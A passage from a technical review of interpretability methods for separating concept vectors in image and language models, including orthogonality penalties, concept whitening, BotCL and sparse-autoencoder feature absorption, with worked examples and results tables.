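| c, c, −c, −c | −0.33 | 12 | 12 |
| c, c, c, c | 1 | 12 | 12 |

Both alternatives have their minimum at orthogonal vectors and give c, c, −c, −c the highest possible penalty, but they treat small overlaps differently. The absolute penalty is the same for the four distinct directions of the tetrahedron as for two pairs of duplicates, whereas the squared penalty is three times as high for the duplicates. Nine pairs with a dot product of 0.1 add as much to the absolute penalty as one pair with 0.9, but only a ninth as much to the squared penalty. The squared penalty is therefore better suited to removing duplicates. It has almost no effect close to a right angle, while the absolute penalty keeps pushing at nearly full strength until the dot product is exactly zero.

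Treating −c as a copy of c is right when scores are plain dot products, because the score on −c is the score on c with the sign reversed. It is less suitable when a threshold removes negative scores, because the two vectors then pick out different patches and may stand for different concepts. Penalising only positive dot products between concept vectors would allow c and −c together but still penalise two copies of c.

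The first version of Yeh and colleagues' preprint compared concepts using image data instead of the angles between concept vectors. It started from clusters of image segments, like those in ACE, and took the absolute dot product of each concept vector with the mean activation of each cluster. It then scaled each concept's values into a profile vector of length 1. The penalty was the sum of the dot products between the profiles of all pairs of concepts.

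Suppose that "stripes" has dot products of 4, 3 and 0 with the means of three clusters. Its profile is (0.8, 0.6, 0). The opposite vector has the same profile, so the pair gets the maximum penalty of 1. If "grass" has dot products of 0, 0 and 5, its profile is (0, 0, 1), which does not overlap with the profile of "stripes". Another term summed the entries of each profile, giving 1.4 for "stripes" and 1 for "grass", to favour concepts associated with few clusters.

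Profiles have no negative entries, so terms cannot cancel in this version. But the result depends on the clusters. For example, if the cluster means are (4, 4) and (3, 3), the orthogonal vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have identical profiles and get the full penalty. The published version needs no clusters, but it averages signed values, which can cancel.

A hard constraint that every dot product be zero is stricter than any of these penalties. It rules out duplicates and limits the number of concepts to the number of entries in the activation. With plain dot products it need not lower completeness, because any set of vectors can be replaced with orthogonal ones that span the same space, but the vectors can change a lot. Making "zebra hide" orthogonal to "stripes" means subtracting 0.96 × stripes from it and scaling the rest to length 1. The result is (0.8, −0.6, 0), the vector from the first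 table, whose cosine with the original "zebra hide" is only 0.28. There is also little reason to expect concept vectors in the network to be orthogonal. Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations* discusses two papers that found that vectors for seemingly independent features are generally not orthogonal.

### Five relevant shapes out of fifteen

Yeh and colleagues tested their search on the synthetic images with 15 shapes mentioned earlier. The shapes have random colours and positions. The network learned to predict 15 yes-or-no labels that depend only on the first five shapes, so a good search should find those five and ignore the other ten. For example, one label is true if shape 3 is present, and another is true if exactly one of shapes 4 and 5 is present. They used 48,000 images for training and 12,000 for evaluation, and the network reached an accuracy of 0.999.

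The automatic measure in this experiment is the alignment score, the average accuracy of detecting the five relevant shapes. The accuracy for each shape comes from whichever concept vector, or its opposite, detects that shape best. A shape counts as detected in an image if the vector's largest dot product over all patches exceeds some constant. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and the full objective reached 0.98.

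Yeh and colleagues also asked 20 graduate students to name the shapes. For each concept, a student looked at the ten nearest patches and chose the most common shape. Each student judged five concepts from each of two methods, and eight students judged each method. A relevant shape counted once, even if a student named it for several concepts.

| Method | Relevant shapes identified, out of 5 |
|---|---|
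| Full objective | 5.0 |
| PCA | 3.875 |
| k-means clustering | 3.75 |
| ACE | 3.0 |

All eight students identified all five shapes from the concepts found with the full objective. Of the concepts from the other methods, two of ACE's showed the same shape, one of PCA's showed two shapes in all ten patches, and one from k-means was unrelated to the labels. Yeh and colleagues attributed the repeated and irrelevant concepts to a lack of completeness, and the mixed ones to a lack of coherence.

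Their explanation for the repeated concepts suggests that it is hard to know how much credit the penalty deserves. The search had five vectors for five shapes, so a duplicate would have left one shape without a vector. If the remaining vectors carry no information about that shape, the label formulas imply that completeness drops from 1 to between 0.68 and 0.88, depending on the shape. The surrogate can then only predict at chance for between 12% and 33% of all combinations of image and label, and each of these lowers the log-probability by about 0.69. Averaged over all combinations, the first term of the objective falls by 0.08 to 0.23.

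If one of five otherwise orthogonal vectors exactly duplicates another, one pair in ten has a dot product of 1, so R₂ is 0.1. With λ₂ at 0.1, the penalty lowers the objective by 0.01. The duplicate lowers it 8 to 23 times as much through the completeness term, so the search could probably have found five different shapes without any penalty.

The additional tests do not show whether the search needs the penalty. The reported ablation reruns the method without the completeness term but keeps the other two terms, so it measures the contribution of completeness rather than that of the penalty. Yeh and colleagues also varied the weights one at a time. Both completeness and alignment stayed above 0.93 for values between 0.05 and 0.3, so a sixfold change in the penalty weight λ₂ made little difference. The penalty may work well throughout this range, or the search may not need it. Setting λ₂ to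 zero and keeping everything else the same would distinguish the two, but the reported range starts at 0.05.

The alignment score could miss duplicates even in such a test because it uses only the best vector for each shape. Ten vectors, five of them copies, can score as high as five distinct ones. The largest dot product between any two vectors, or the students' count of distinct shapes, would be more informative.

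Results from the first version of the preprint suggest that the extra terms contribute something, at least in their older form. Yeh and colleagues ran the search with two definitions of completeness. One measured how well the network performs on the part of the activation that the concepts cover, and the other measured how much less its outputs vary once that part is removed.

| Method | Completeness, first definition | Completeness, second definition | Alignment |
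|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the first definition | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| Search for the second definition | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| PCA | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| ACE | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Clustering alone | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The two searches found vectors with very different completeness scores, yet both sets matched the shapes better than the other methods did. Both searches used the clusters and the two extra terms, which may explain the similar alignment. But clustering alone did worst, so the clusters were not enough. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the penalty from that of the term that favours few clusters, and either definition of completeness may also have helped.

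### Near-duplicates among the animal concepts

The animal photographs are a harder test for the penalty, because the search had many more vectors than it probably needed. In the first version of the preprint, eight concepts already had a completeness of 0.99 by the first of the two older definitions. The published experiment used 70 concepts. With that many vectors, a duplicate reduces completeness little or not at all, so preventing duplicates depends mostly on the penalty.

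Yeh and colleagues set both weights to 10 for this network, an Inception-V3 image classifier, a hundred times their value for the synthetic images. They explain that a deeper network is harder to optimise and that stronger regularisation keeps the concepts interpretable. Some of the 70 vectors still nearly coincided despite the penalty. They deleted vectors whose dot product with another was above 0.95, which left 53 concepts, so about a quarter of the vectors had been within 18 degrees of another one.

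The formula for R₂ offers an explanation. There are 2,415 pairs among 70 vectors, and each contributes only 1/2,415 of the average. A pair with a dot product of 0.95 raises R₂ by 0.0004, which lowers the objective by 0.004 when λ₂ is 10. Suppose that one of the two vectors could move to a direction orthogonal to the other, without changing its average overlap with the rest, but that its dot product with its nearest patches would fall by δ. The move improves the objective only if

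λ₂ × 2 × 0.95 / (m(m − 1)) > λ₁ × δ / m.

With equal weights, this simplifies to δ < 1.9 / (m − 1). For five vectors the limit is 0.475, so the penalty would separate almost any pair of duplicates. For 70 vectors the limit is 0.028, so a duplicate would move only if another group of patches were almost as tightly packed as the one it already points at.

The weights cancel in this comparison if they are equal. Raising both from 0.1 to 10 strengthens the two extra terms relative to completeness, but it does not strengthen the penalty relative to the nearest-patch term, which draws vectors together. An analyst who wants fewer duplicates would have to raise λ₂ alone. Squaring the dot products would not help much if the penalty still averaged over all pairs. The penalty could instead average the largest dot product that each of the 70 vectors has with any other vector. The limit on δ would then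 be 1.9 for any number of vectors, as long as neither of the two has another close neighbour.

Cancellation could also have hidden the duplicates. If each of the 17 deleted vectors had one near-twin with a dot product of 0.95, those 17 pairs would add 16.15 to the sum over all pairs. The other 2,398 pairs would offset this if their dot products averaged −0.007, which corresponds to an angle of about 90.4°. R₂ could therefore be zero even if some of the 70 vectors were near-duplicates.

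A penalty without cancellation can also leave concepts that look the same to a reader. Among the eight concepts in the first version of the preprint, two showed stripes and two showed ripples. One of the stripe concepts seemed to have thicker stripes, but Yeh and colleagues saw no significant difference between the nearest patches of the two ripple concepts. The search that found these concepts used the penalty on profiles, which is high for similar concepts whatever the sign. Either the penalty was too weak to separate the ripple concepts, or their vectors differ in a way that the nearest patches do not show.

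Deleting near-duplicates after the search is simple and does not depend on how many vectors there are. But it requires a cut-off, and 0.95 is a matter of judgement. "Stripes" and "zebra hide", with a dot product of 0.96, would count as duplicates and one would be deleted, whereas a pair with 0.94 would remain. Deletion also wastes the spare vectors, since the 17 that Yeh and colleagues removed might have represented other concepts if the search had moved them elsewhere.

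## Separating the vectors of labelled concepts in a trained network

If two discovered concepts have nearly the same vector, an analyst can delete one of them. But concepts that people have labelled, such as "beard" and "necktie", each need a vector even if their vectors nearly coincide. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty to rotate such vectors apart without changing the trained network.

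### How correlated labels tilt a vector

Their main example is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes. Beards and neckties often appear together there, because both occur mostly on men. Each vector is normally fitted without regard to the other labels. Erogullari and colleagues start from pattern vectors, which minimise

‖Z − t wᵀ − b‖².

Each row of Z is the activation of one image, t contains 1 for images with the concept and −1 for the rest, w is the concept vector before scaling to length 1, and b is a constant. The solution points from the mean activation of the images without the concept to the mean activation of those with it.

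A small example shows what goes wrong. Take 80 photographs and a network that stores beards in the first entry of its activation and neckties in the second:

| Photographs | Beard | Necktie | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | yes | yes | (1, 1) |
| 10 | yes | no | (1, 0) |
| 10 | no | yes | (0, 1) |
| 30 | no | no | (0, 0) |

The mean activation is (1, 0.75) with a beard and (0, 0.25) without, so the beard vector points along (1, 0.5). By the same calculation, the necktie vector points along (0.5, 1). Their cosine is 0.8, although the labels have a correlation of only 0.5 and the network represents the two concepts in orthogonal directions.

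Comparing only photographs without neckties would give (1, 0), the correct direction for beards. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) similarly recommends fitting the vector on images of a single class when a concept is correlated with a network's classes. Another solution is to regress the activations on both labels at once, which gives (1, 0) for beards and (0, 1) for neckties. Both approaches need photographs that show one concept without the other. If every bearded man wore a necktie and nobody else did, no method could determine from these photographs which entry stands for which concept.

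### What tilted vectors do to an explanation

Tilted vectors can give a high TCAV score to a concept the network does not use. If the output in the example depends only on neckties, its gradient is (0, 1). A step along the beard vector still raises the output for every photograph, so "beard" gets the maximum score of 1.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, tested this by training networks on three versions of a synthetic image dataset, in which objects vary in colour, shape and texture. When all combinations were equally common, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. When only triangles could be red, their cosine similarity was slightly positive. When red and triangles always occurred together, it was close to the similarity between repeated vectors for the same concept.

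They then calculated TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. In the first version, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers, but in the second, "red" did too. The network had correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that it used colour. The lack of errors is good evidence that the network did not need red, but a network that used red as additional evidence for a triangle could also have made no errors. The high score for "red" may therefore be partly correct.

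Concepts that exclude each other often had vectors with negative cosine similarity. An object has only one colour, so the "red" vector also encodes "not blue" and "not green".

The choice of comparison images can also change the direction of a concept's vector. In a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, one would expect "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures" to have dissimilar vectors. When Nicolson and colleagues fitted both against images without vascular structures, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.11, while "regular vascular structures" had a zero or negative cosine similarity with every other concept. They suspect that the shared comparison images caused this, since the pattern disappeared when they used random images. But with random images, the classifiers for the medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate, and they concluded that neither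 set of vectors could produce meaningful TCAV scores.

Their formal definition of entanglement requires more than a high cosine. A vector for one concept is entangled with a second concept only if every example of the second scores higher on it than every non-example. The beard vector above is not entangled with neckties under this definition, because a man with only a necktie scores lower on it than a man with only a beard. Cosines are therefore the more sensitive warning sign, and Nicolson and colleagues use them in their experiments.

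### A penalty on the matrix of cosines

Erogullari and colleagues fit all the vectors together and minimise

fitting loss + α × ‖CCᵀ − I‖².

The rows of C are the concept vectors, scaled to length 1, so CCᵀ is the table of their cosines. If the vectors were all orthogonal, this table would equal I, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The penalty is the sum of the squared cosines over all ordered pairs of different vectors, so positive and negative overlaps cannot cancel as they can in Yeh and colleagues' signed average. For the beard and necktie vectors, the penalty is 2 × 0.8² = 1.28.

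Adding the penalty can recover the correct directions even though it contains no information about where they lie. In the 80-photograph example, forcing the vectors to be orthogonal raises the fitting loss by an amount proportional to 0.5 + 1.5 sin²θ, where θ is the angle by which the pair is rotated away from (1, 0) and (0, 1). This increase is smallest at θ = 0, so the best-fitting orthogonal pair is the correct one. This remains true if one concept is more common than the other or changes the activation more. The result, which is not part of Erogullari and colleagues' account, requires that the effects of the concepts add up and that the network's own directions are orthogonal. If those directions are not orthogonal, no orthogonal pair can match both, but regression on both labels still could.

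An analyst can also adjust the penalty on chosen pairs by multiplying their entries in CCᵀ − I by a factor β. The entries are then squared, so β = 100 multiplies the penalty on a chosen pair by 10,000. A β below 1 relaxes the penalty, for example on two concepts that ought to overlap.

To track progress, Erogullari and colleagues define the orthogonality of a concept as 1 minus the average absolute cosine between its vector and each of the others. A concept with cosines of 0.8 and −0.2 to two others has an orthogonality of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. As with Yeh and colleagues' penalty, averaging over many pairs can hide duplicates. If two of 40 vectors were identical and all other pairs were orthogonal, the average orthogonality would still be 0.999.

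### Results on faces and synthetic birds

The experiments used CelebA and FunnyBirds, a data set of synthetic images of 50 kinds of birds with labelled body parts. Erogullari and colleagues correlated the birds' beaks and tails, so that each type of beak appeared with one type of tail in 70% of cases and with each of the two others in 15%. On both data sets they trained VGG16 and ResNet18, two image classifiers from the mid-2010s, and fitted the vectors at the last convolutional layer. They started with separately fitted pattern vectors and trained them for another 300 passes through the data, with α set to 0.01 or 0.1.

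AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, was used to check whether the vectors still detected their concepts. If every image that has a concept is paired with every image that doesn't, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the image with the concept scores higher on it. For example, if images of three bearded men score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 on "beard" and images of two beardless men score 0.5 and 0.1, five of the six pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.83.

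In all four combinations of network and data set, the vectors became orthogonal or nearly so. In most of them the average AUROC first rose, then fell and settled slightly below its initial value. The paper shows these values only in graphs.

Erogullari and colleagues also varied α from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ for VGG16 on CelebA, this time starting from random vectors. Values between 0.0001 and 1 gave both high orthogonality and a high AUROC, but larger values sharply reduced AUROC. This range may not work for other networks, because the right α depends on the size of the fitting loss, which varies with the scale of the activations.

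The average also hides differences between concepts. The AUROC of "Pale Skin" rose the most, that of "Young" fell the most, and that of "Black Hair" hardly changed. Erogullari and colleagues describe this as a redistribution of detection accuracy between concepts. One possible reason is that a tilted vector uses information about correlated concepts. For example, information about neckties would help a vector detect beards if beards were hard to see, but if they were easy to see, it would mostly cause errors for beardless men in neckties. A drop in AUROC may therefore mean that the penalty removed information about other concepts, as intended.

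### Why AUROC cannot show that a concept is isolated

In the example of the 80 photographs, AUROC does not distinguish the tilted beard vector (1, 0.5) from the correct vector (1, 0). Both rank every bearded man above every beardless one, so both have an AUROC of 1. Even the necktie direction (0, 1) detects beards with an AUROC of 0.75, counting equal scores as half. With 20 photographs of each combination of beard and necktie, its AUROC would be 0.5. Erogullari and colleagues measured AUROC on data with the same correlations that tilted the vectors, so a high value does not show that a vector represents only its own concept.

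Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, demonstrated the same weakness with classification accuracy. They trained a linear classifier to detect a concept such as "horse" in the activations of ResNet50 and collected images without horses that it misclassified as horses. They then trained a second classifier with only these images as positive examples. Across 148 concepts, the second kind of classifier detected the real concept with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the first kind and 50% for guessing.

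The vectors of the two classifiers had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors of "sink" and "toilet". Part of the similarity between the classifiers' vectors comes from the procedure, because the first classifier selected the training images for the second. The accuracy of 74% is the stronger result, since it shows how accurate a vector can be using only correlated cues. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend checking instead whether a vector responds to the part of the image that contains the concept.

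### A timestamp and a box

A planted correlation allows a better test, because researchers know which concept is which. Erogullari and colleagues added a timestamp to 40% of the CelebA photographs with blond hair and to 0.5% of the others. They added a white box to half of the photographs with a timestamp and to a tenth of those without. They then trained VGG16 to recognise blond hair. The network did poorly on test photographs that all had a timestamp, which confirmed that it had learned to use the timestamp as a shortcut.

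To suppress the shortcut, they subtracted each activation's component along the timestamp vector. With the separately fitted vector, accuracy improved slightly on the photographs with timestamps but dropped substantially on clean ones, which had neither timestamps nor boxes. With the vector from the penalised fit (α = 1, β = 100), the network did well on both. A heat map for the separately fitted vector highlighted both the timestamp and the box, whereas the heat map for the penalised vector focused on the timestamp.

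The correlation with blond hair is a more likely main cause of the drop on clean photographs than the box, since these photographs contain no boxes. If 200 of 1,000 photographs show blond hair, 80 of these have a timestamp, compared with 4 of the other 800. Blond hair then appears in 95% of the photographs with a timestamp and 13% of those without. If the activation has one entry for the timestamp and one for blond hair, the separately fitted timestamp vector points along (1, 0.82). Subtracting this direction turns a clean blond photograph from (0, 1) into (−0.49, 0.60). The photograph loses 40% of its evidence for blond hair, and the negative first entry lowers its blond-hair score further because the network uses timestamps as evidence of blond hair. Subtracting along (1, 0) would leave the photograph unchanged.

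This is the best evidence for the penalty, because accuracy on clean photographs depends on the vector isolating the timestamp, not just detecting it. But it comes from one network and one planted pair. A timestamp also looks nothing like a box or a hairstyle, so the network may well have stored them in nearly orthogonal directions, which suits the penalty best. Concepts that look alike, such as "beard" and "moustache", would be a harder test.

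Erogullari and colleagues also tried adding a concept, using a generative model that converts an image of a face into activations and back. Moving the activations along the original "necktie" vector added a necktie, but also other features such as a moustache and eyeglasses. The orthogonal vector added the necktie with fewer side effects. The evidence consists of example faces. Counting moustaches and eyeglasses in many edited faces would show how often the difference occurs.

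### Other ways to separate correlated concepts

Some of the overlap comes from using pattern vectors. A linear classifier trained on the 80 photographs can detect beards from the first entry alone and has no need to tilt towards neckties. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SwordBench*, compared 16 methods for finding concept vectors on more recent image models. One test removed a CelebA concept from photographs that did not show it and measured how much this lowered the accuracy of recognising whether the person was male. Ideally, nothing should change. These are the averages over all concepts for DINOv2, a model trained without labels:

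| Method | AUROC | Highest cosine with another concept | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Pattern vector | 0.83 | 0.82 | 15.3 |
| AurA | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

The first two methods, both linear classifiers, had little overlap and caused almost no damage without any penalty. The comparison did not include Erogullari and colleagues' method, so it does not show whether penalised pattern vectors would do as well. They chose pattern vectors because the weights of a linear classifier also reflect noise and unrelated features.

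Pattern vectors sometimes did better than classifiers. In another test, Zaigrajew and colleagues overlaid watermarks on photographs and used each photograph both with and without a watermark, so no other concept was correlated with the watermark. In one case, removing the watermark's direction with a pattern vector recovered 89% of the lost accuracy, compared with 61% for the support vector machine.

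AurA weights each entry of the activation by how well that entry alone detects the concept. Its vectors have no negative entries, so high cosines between them are expected. They overlapped as much as the pattern vectors but did far less damage, so a low cosine is not necessary for removing a concept cleanly. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that separation is not sufficient either. In its tests of concepts such as sentiment and tense in text, changing one feature often affected several concepts, even when the features hardly interacted with one another.

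In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) object that forcing vectors to be orthogonal addresses only one consequence of analysing each concept in isolation. Two of them also co-wrote the paper on the penalty. Their method, ICON, considers all the labelled concepts and the correct outcome together and measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one explains. It first combines the labels into a few uncorrelated components that vary closely with the activations. Within each component, it then credits the concepts in order, starting with the one with the largest weight.

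Suppose that in one component "beard" alone explains 60% of the variation, "necktie" alone explains 30%, and the two together explain 65%. If "beard" has the larger weight, it gets 60% and "necktie" gets the remaining 5%. Shapley values would average over both orders, giving "beard" 47.5% and "necktie" 17.5%. ICON's rule gives little credit to concepts that are merely correlated with an important one. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that this is a convention, because the data do not determine which concept should get the shared part.

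ICON was tested on a network trained to classify skin lesions, using images with an artificial timestamp that had never appeared in the network's training data. The network could not have learned to rely on the timestamp, so its importance should have been zero. The timestamp's correlation with another artefact, which the network did use, was then raised from 0.32 to 0.95. ICON gave the timestamp less than 1% of the total importance throughout, while pattern vectors gave it about 9%.

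ICON assumes that the network represents concepts linearly, and it cannot identify unlabelled concepts. However, it measures how much of the variation the labelled concepts leave unexplained, which a set of orthogonal vectors does not show. Rane and colleagues compared ICON only with methods that fit each vector separately and with standard statistical measures, so it is not known whether ICON would also outperform vectors fitted with the penalty.

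## Separation built into the training of networks and sparse autoencoders

The penalties described so far act on vectors in a network whose weights stay fixed. If that network mixes two concepts in its activations, the vectors can only represent the mixture. Some researchers therefore train the network itself to separate concepts. Others keep the network fixed, train a sparse autoencoder on its activations, and add a penalty to the autoencoder's loss.

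### Directions, scores and regions

Training can separate the vectors of two concepts, their concept scores across inputs, or the image regions they respond to. The 80 photographs of beards and neckties show how the first two differ. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but their scores have the same correlation as the labels, 0.5. To make the scores uncorrelated while keeping (1, 0) for beards, one would have to use (−0.45, 0.89) for neckties, which is 117 degrees from the beard vector. In general, the covariance of two concept scores is

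cov(v₁ · a, v₂ · a) = v₁ᵀ Σ v₂,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Orthogonal vectors are guaranteed to have uncorrelated scores only if the entries of the activation are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

Concepts that occupy separate regions of an image can still have correlated scores or similar vectors. The wheels and windows of a car are in different parts of a photograph, but their scores rise and fall together because nearly every car has both. The left and right wheels are also in different parts, yet one vector fits both. By contrast, the redness and roundness of a ball occupy the same region but can have orthogonal vectors.

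### Concept whitening

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, separate the concept scores. They replace one normalisation layer of an image classifier with a module that works in two steps. The first step, whitening, subtracts the mean activation μ and multiplies the result by a matrix W:

ψ(a) = W(a − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹.

The entries of ψ(a) are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Rotating them does not change this, so the second step can choose any rotation. It looks for axes q₁, …, q_k at right angles to one another that maximise

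Σ_j (average of q_j · ψ(a) over the examples of concept j).

A rotation gives each concept its own axis, chosen so that the concept's examples score as high on it as possible while the axes stay at right angles to one another. The examples can come from a separate labelled dataset. Training alternates between the usual classification steps and updating the rotation, which happens every 20 batches.

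For the 80 photographs, the mean activation is (0.5, 0.5). With a symmetric W, the best rotation leaves the axes where they are, and the scores become:

| Photograph shows | Beard score | Necktie score |
|---|---|---|
| both | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| beard only | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| necktie only | −1.41 | 1.41 |
| neither | −0.82 | −0.82 |

The two scores are now uncorrelated, but a man with only a beard scores lower on "necktie" than someone with neither. In a real network, the earlier layers continue to learn and may produce different activations, but they cannot remove the conflict, because two uncorrelated scores cannot both match labels that have a correlation of 0.5. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that full decorrelation may be too strict for concepts such as "airplane" and "sky", and suggest grouping the axes so that only axes in the same group may be correlated.

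The module barely reduces accuracy. Chen and colleagues took networks already trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, replaced one layer with the module, and trained them for one more pass through the data. They used three concepts at a time, all of them objects cropped from another collection.

| Network | Original accuracy (%) | With concept whitening (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6 | 53.3 |
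| ResNet18 | 54.5 | 53.9 |
| ResNet50 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3 | 55.5 |

Separation was measured as the ratio of the cosine similarity of activations between concepts to the similarity within concepts. For seven concepts in ResNet18, the average ratio was 0.94 in the standard network and 0.35 in the network with whitening. A third network, the closest thing to an ablation, kept the standard layer but added a loss for classifying the concepts along the layer's first axes. Its ratio was 0.85, so training on concept labels alone produced little separation.

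These ratios measure something close to what the module enforces, and they don't show that images of the same concept also became much less alike. The average cosine between different concepts fell from about 0.74 to 0.05. Dividing these figures by the ratios suggests that the cosine within a concept also fell, from roughly 0.8 to 0.14.

The evidence from labels is better. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the axes generally detected their concepts with a higher AUROC than TCAV vectors or the best single filter. In the 16th layer, the AUROC was 0.993 for "airplane", 0.966 for "person" and 0.906 for "bed". But each test image was cropped to one object, which weakens the correlations that make separation difficult, and the evaluation included no study with people. An axis also need not represent what its label suggests. In the example images for the second layer, the "airplane" axis responded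 to white or grey objects on a blue background.

Because the module changes the network, its axes explain the retrained network and not the one it replaced.

### Losses inside concept bottlenecks

*Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced BotCL (Bottleneck Concept Learner), which learns its own concepts while it learns to classify images. For each concept, it compares a learned vector with every position in the image and produces an attention map, whose weights are high where the concept appears. The concept's presence score is the sum of these weights, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. A single linear layer then predicts the class from the presence scores alone.

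The attention map also picks out the concept's content in an image. Multiplying the activation at each position by its weight and adding up the results gives a content vector v_k for concept k. BotCL's two separation losses use these vectors:

consistency loss = −(average cosine between the v_k of different images that contain concept k)

distinctiveness loss = average cosine between the mean content vectors of different concepts.

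Suppose the activations at a car's left wheel, window and right wheel are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). A concept that attends to the left wheel and one that attends to the window have a cosine of 0, so they incur no distinctiveness loss. Concepts for the left and right wheels have a cosine of 1 and incur the maximum loss, although their regions do not overlap. The loss thus depends on what the regions contain rather than where they are. The presence scores for wheels and windows can still be perfectly correlated. Like Yeh and colleagues' penalty, the loss averages signed cosines, which can cancel.

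A third loss, the contrastive loss, makes the presence scores similar for images of the same class and different for images of different classes. With all three losses and 50 concepts, BotCL had an accuracy of 0.740 on photographs of 200 bird species, compared with 0.731 for an ordinary ResNet18. On 200 ImageNet classes, the accuracies were 0.795 and 0.786. BotCL did not stay competitive when there were more than 200 classes.

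In the ablation, most of this came from the contrastive loss. Changing the weights of the consistency and distinctiveness losses hardly affected accuracy on either data set, although accuracy on the bird data set dropped slightly when the weights were zero. Large weights made training fail. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of concepts may be highly arbitrary, since different sets can reach similar accuracy.

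Wang and colleagues measured BotCL's concepts against labels on Yeh and colleagues' synthetic dataset of 15 shapes. With 15 concepts, BotCL scored 0.925 for how well a concept covers its shape, and k-means clustering scored 0.816. Wang and colleagues call this score completeness, but it does not measure recovered accuracy. For purity, which is high when a concept covers only one shape, BotCL scored 0.744 and k-means 0.978. Many of BotCL's concepts covered several shapes despite the distinctiveness loss.

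Wang and colleagues also tested each bird concept by showing 30 participants images with the attention map. Participants chose phrases that described the highlighted regions or answered that the regions had nothing in common.

| Bird concepts | Found something in common | Pairs of participants with the same answer | Overlap between concepts (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated by the researchers | 0.949 | 0.595 | 0.512 |
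| BotCL | 0.874 | 0.530 | 0.549 |
| Random scribbles | 0.212 | 0.198 | 0.574 |

People found BotCL's concepts almost as recognisable as the researchers' own. In the last column, which is the relevant one for separation, BotCL's score was only 40% of the way from that of random scribbles to that of annotated concepts. On handwritten digits it was 65% of the way. The study did not test BotCL without the separation losses, so it cannot show whether they helped.

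If the training data have concept labels, a loss can separate the concepts' representations directly. Sheth and Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, add a concept orthogonal loss to a concept bottleneck model. They apply it to the last layer that the concept predictions share with an auxiliary prediction of the class. The loss is meant to make the concept predictions more accurate, as measured against the labels. As with AUROC, higher accuracy would not show that the concepts are isolated.

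### Loss recovered

In sparse autoencoders, the counterpart of the completeness score is the reconstruction error. The encoder computes a score for each vector in a dictionary and sets most of the scores to zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the vectors with nonzero scores. A dictionary vector together with its score is called a latent. Training minimises the reconstruction error while limiting the number or total size of the nonzero scores.

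To test the result on a language model, one replaces the activations of a layer with the rebuilt ones and lets the rest of the model predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If L is the cross-entropy loss of these predictions,

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_rebuilt) / (L_zero − L_model),

where L_model is the original model's loss and L_zero is the loss after setting all the activations of the layer to zero. The formula resembles that of the completeness score, with zeroed activations in place of random guessing. But the decoder learns to rebuild activations, not to produce correct labels, so it cannot look up the right answer as a flexible g can.

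The baseline makes loss recovered insensitive. In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) measured the losses for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from 2024, using sparse autoencoders with about 70 active latents per token, but did not report L_zero. The last column therefore assumes that L_zero equals the loss from guessing uniformly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens, which is about 12.45.

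| Activations | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.4533 | 1 |
| Rebuilt by BatchTopK | 2.5312 | 0.992 |
| Rebuilt by OrtSAE | 2.5319 | 0.992 |
| Rebuilt by a ReLU autoencoder | 2.6562 | 0.980 |

BatchTopK, a standard autoencoder, keeps only the largest scores in each batch. The older ReLU type raises the loss 2.6 times as much as BatchTopK, but its loss recovered is only about one percentage point lower. OrtSAE, which adds a separation penalty to BatchTopK, raises the loss by almost the same amount as BatchTopK. Korznikov and colleagues find the same result when they compare the model's predictions before and after replacing its activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which measures agreement with the model rather than with the correct token.

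### How sparsity causes absorption

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still have misleading latents. In feature absorption, a latent for a specific concept fires in place of a more general one on some inputs. For example, a latent for "starts with S" may fire on most words that start with S but not on "short", because the latent for "short" already includes the direction for the initial letter. Someone inspecting the general latent would not expect this gap.

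Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, reproduced absorption with four artificial features in orthogonal directions. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. Absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another, so orthogonal directions in the data are not enough to prevent it.

The limit on active scores causes this. If the general concept is (1, 0) and the specific one is (0, 1), an input with both has the activation (1, 1). A dictionary with these two vectors needs two active latents, each with a score of 1, for a total of 2. A dictionary with (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) rebuilds the same activation with one latent and a score of 1.41. Both dictionaries also rebuild inputs that have only the general concept. Since the specific concept never occurs alone, the second dictionary is never at a disadvantage.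 Its two vectors have a cosine of 0.71.

### OrtSAE

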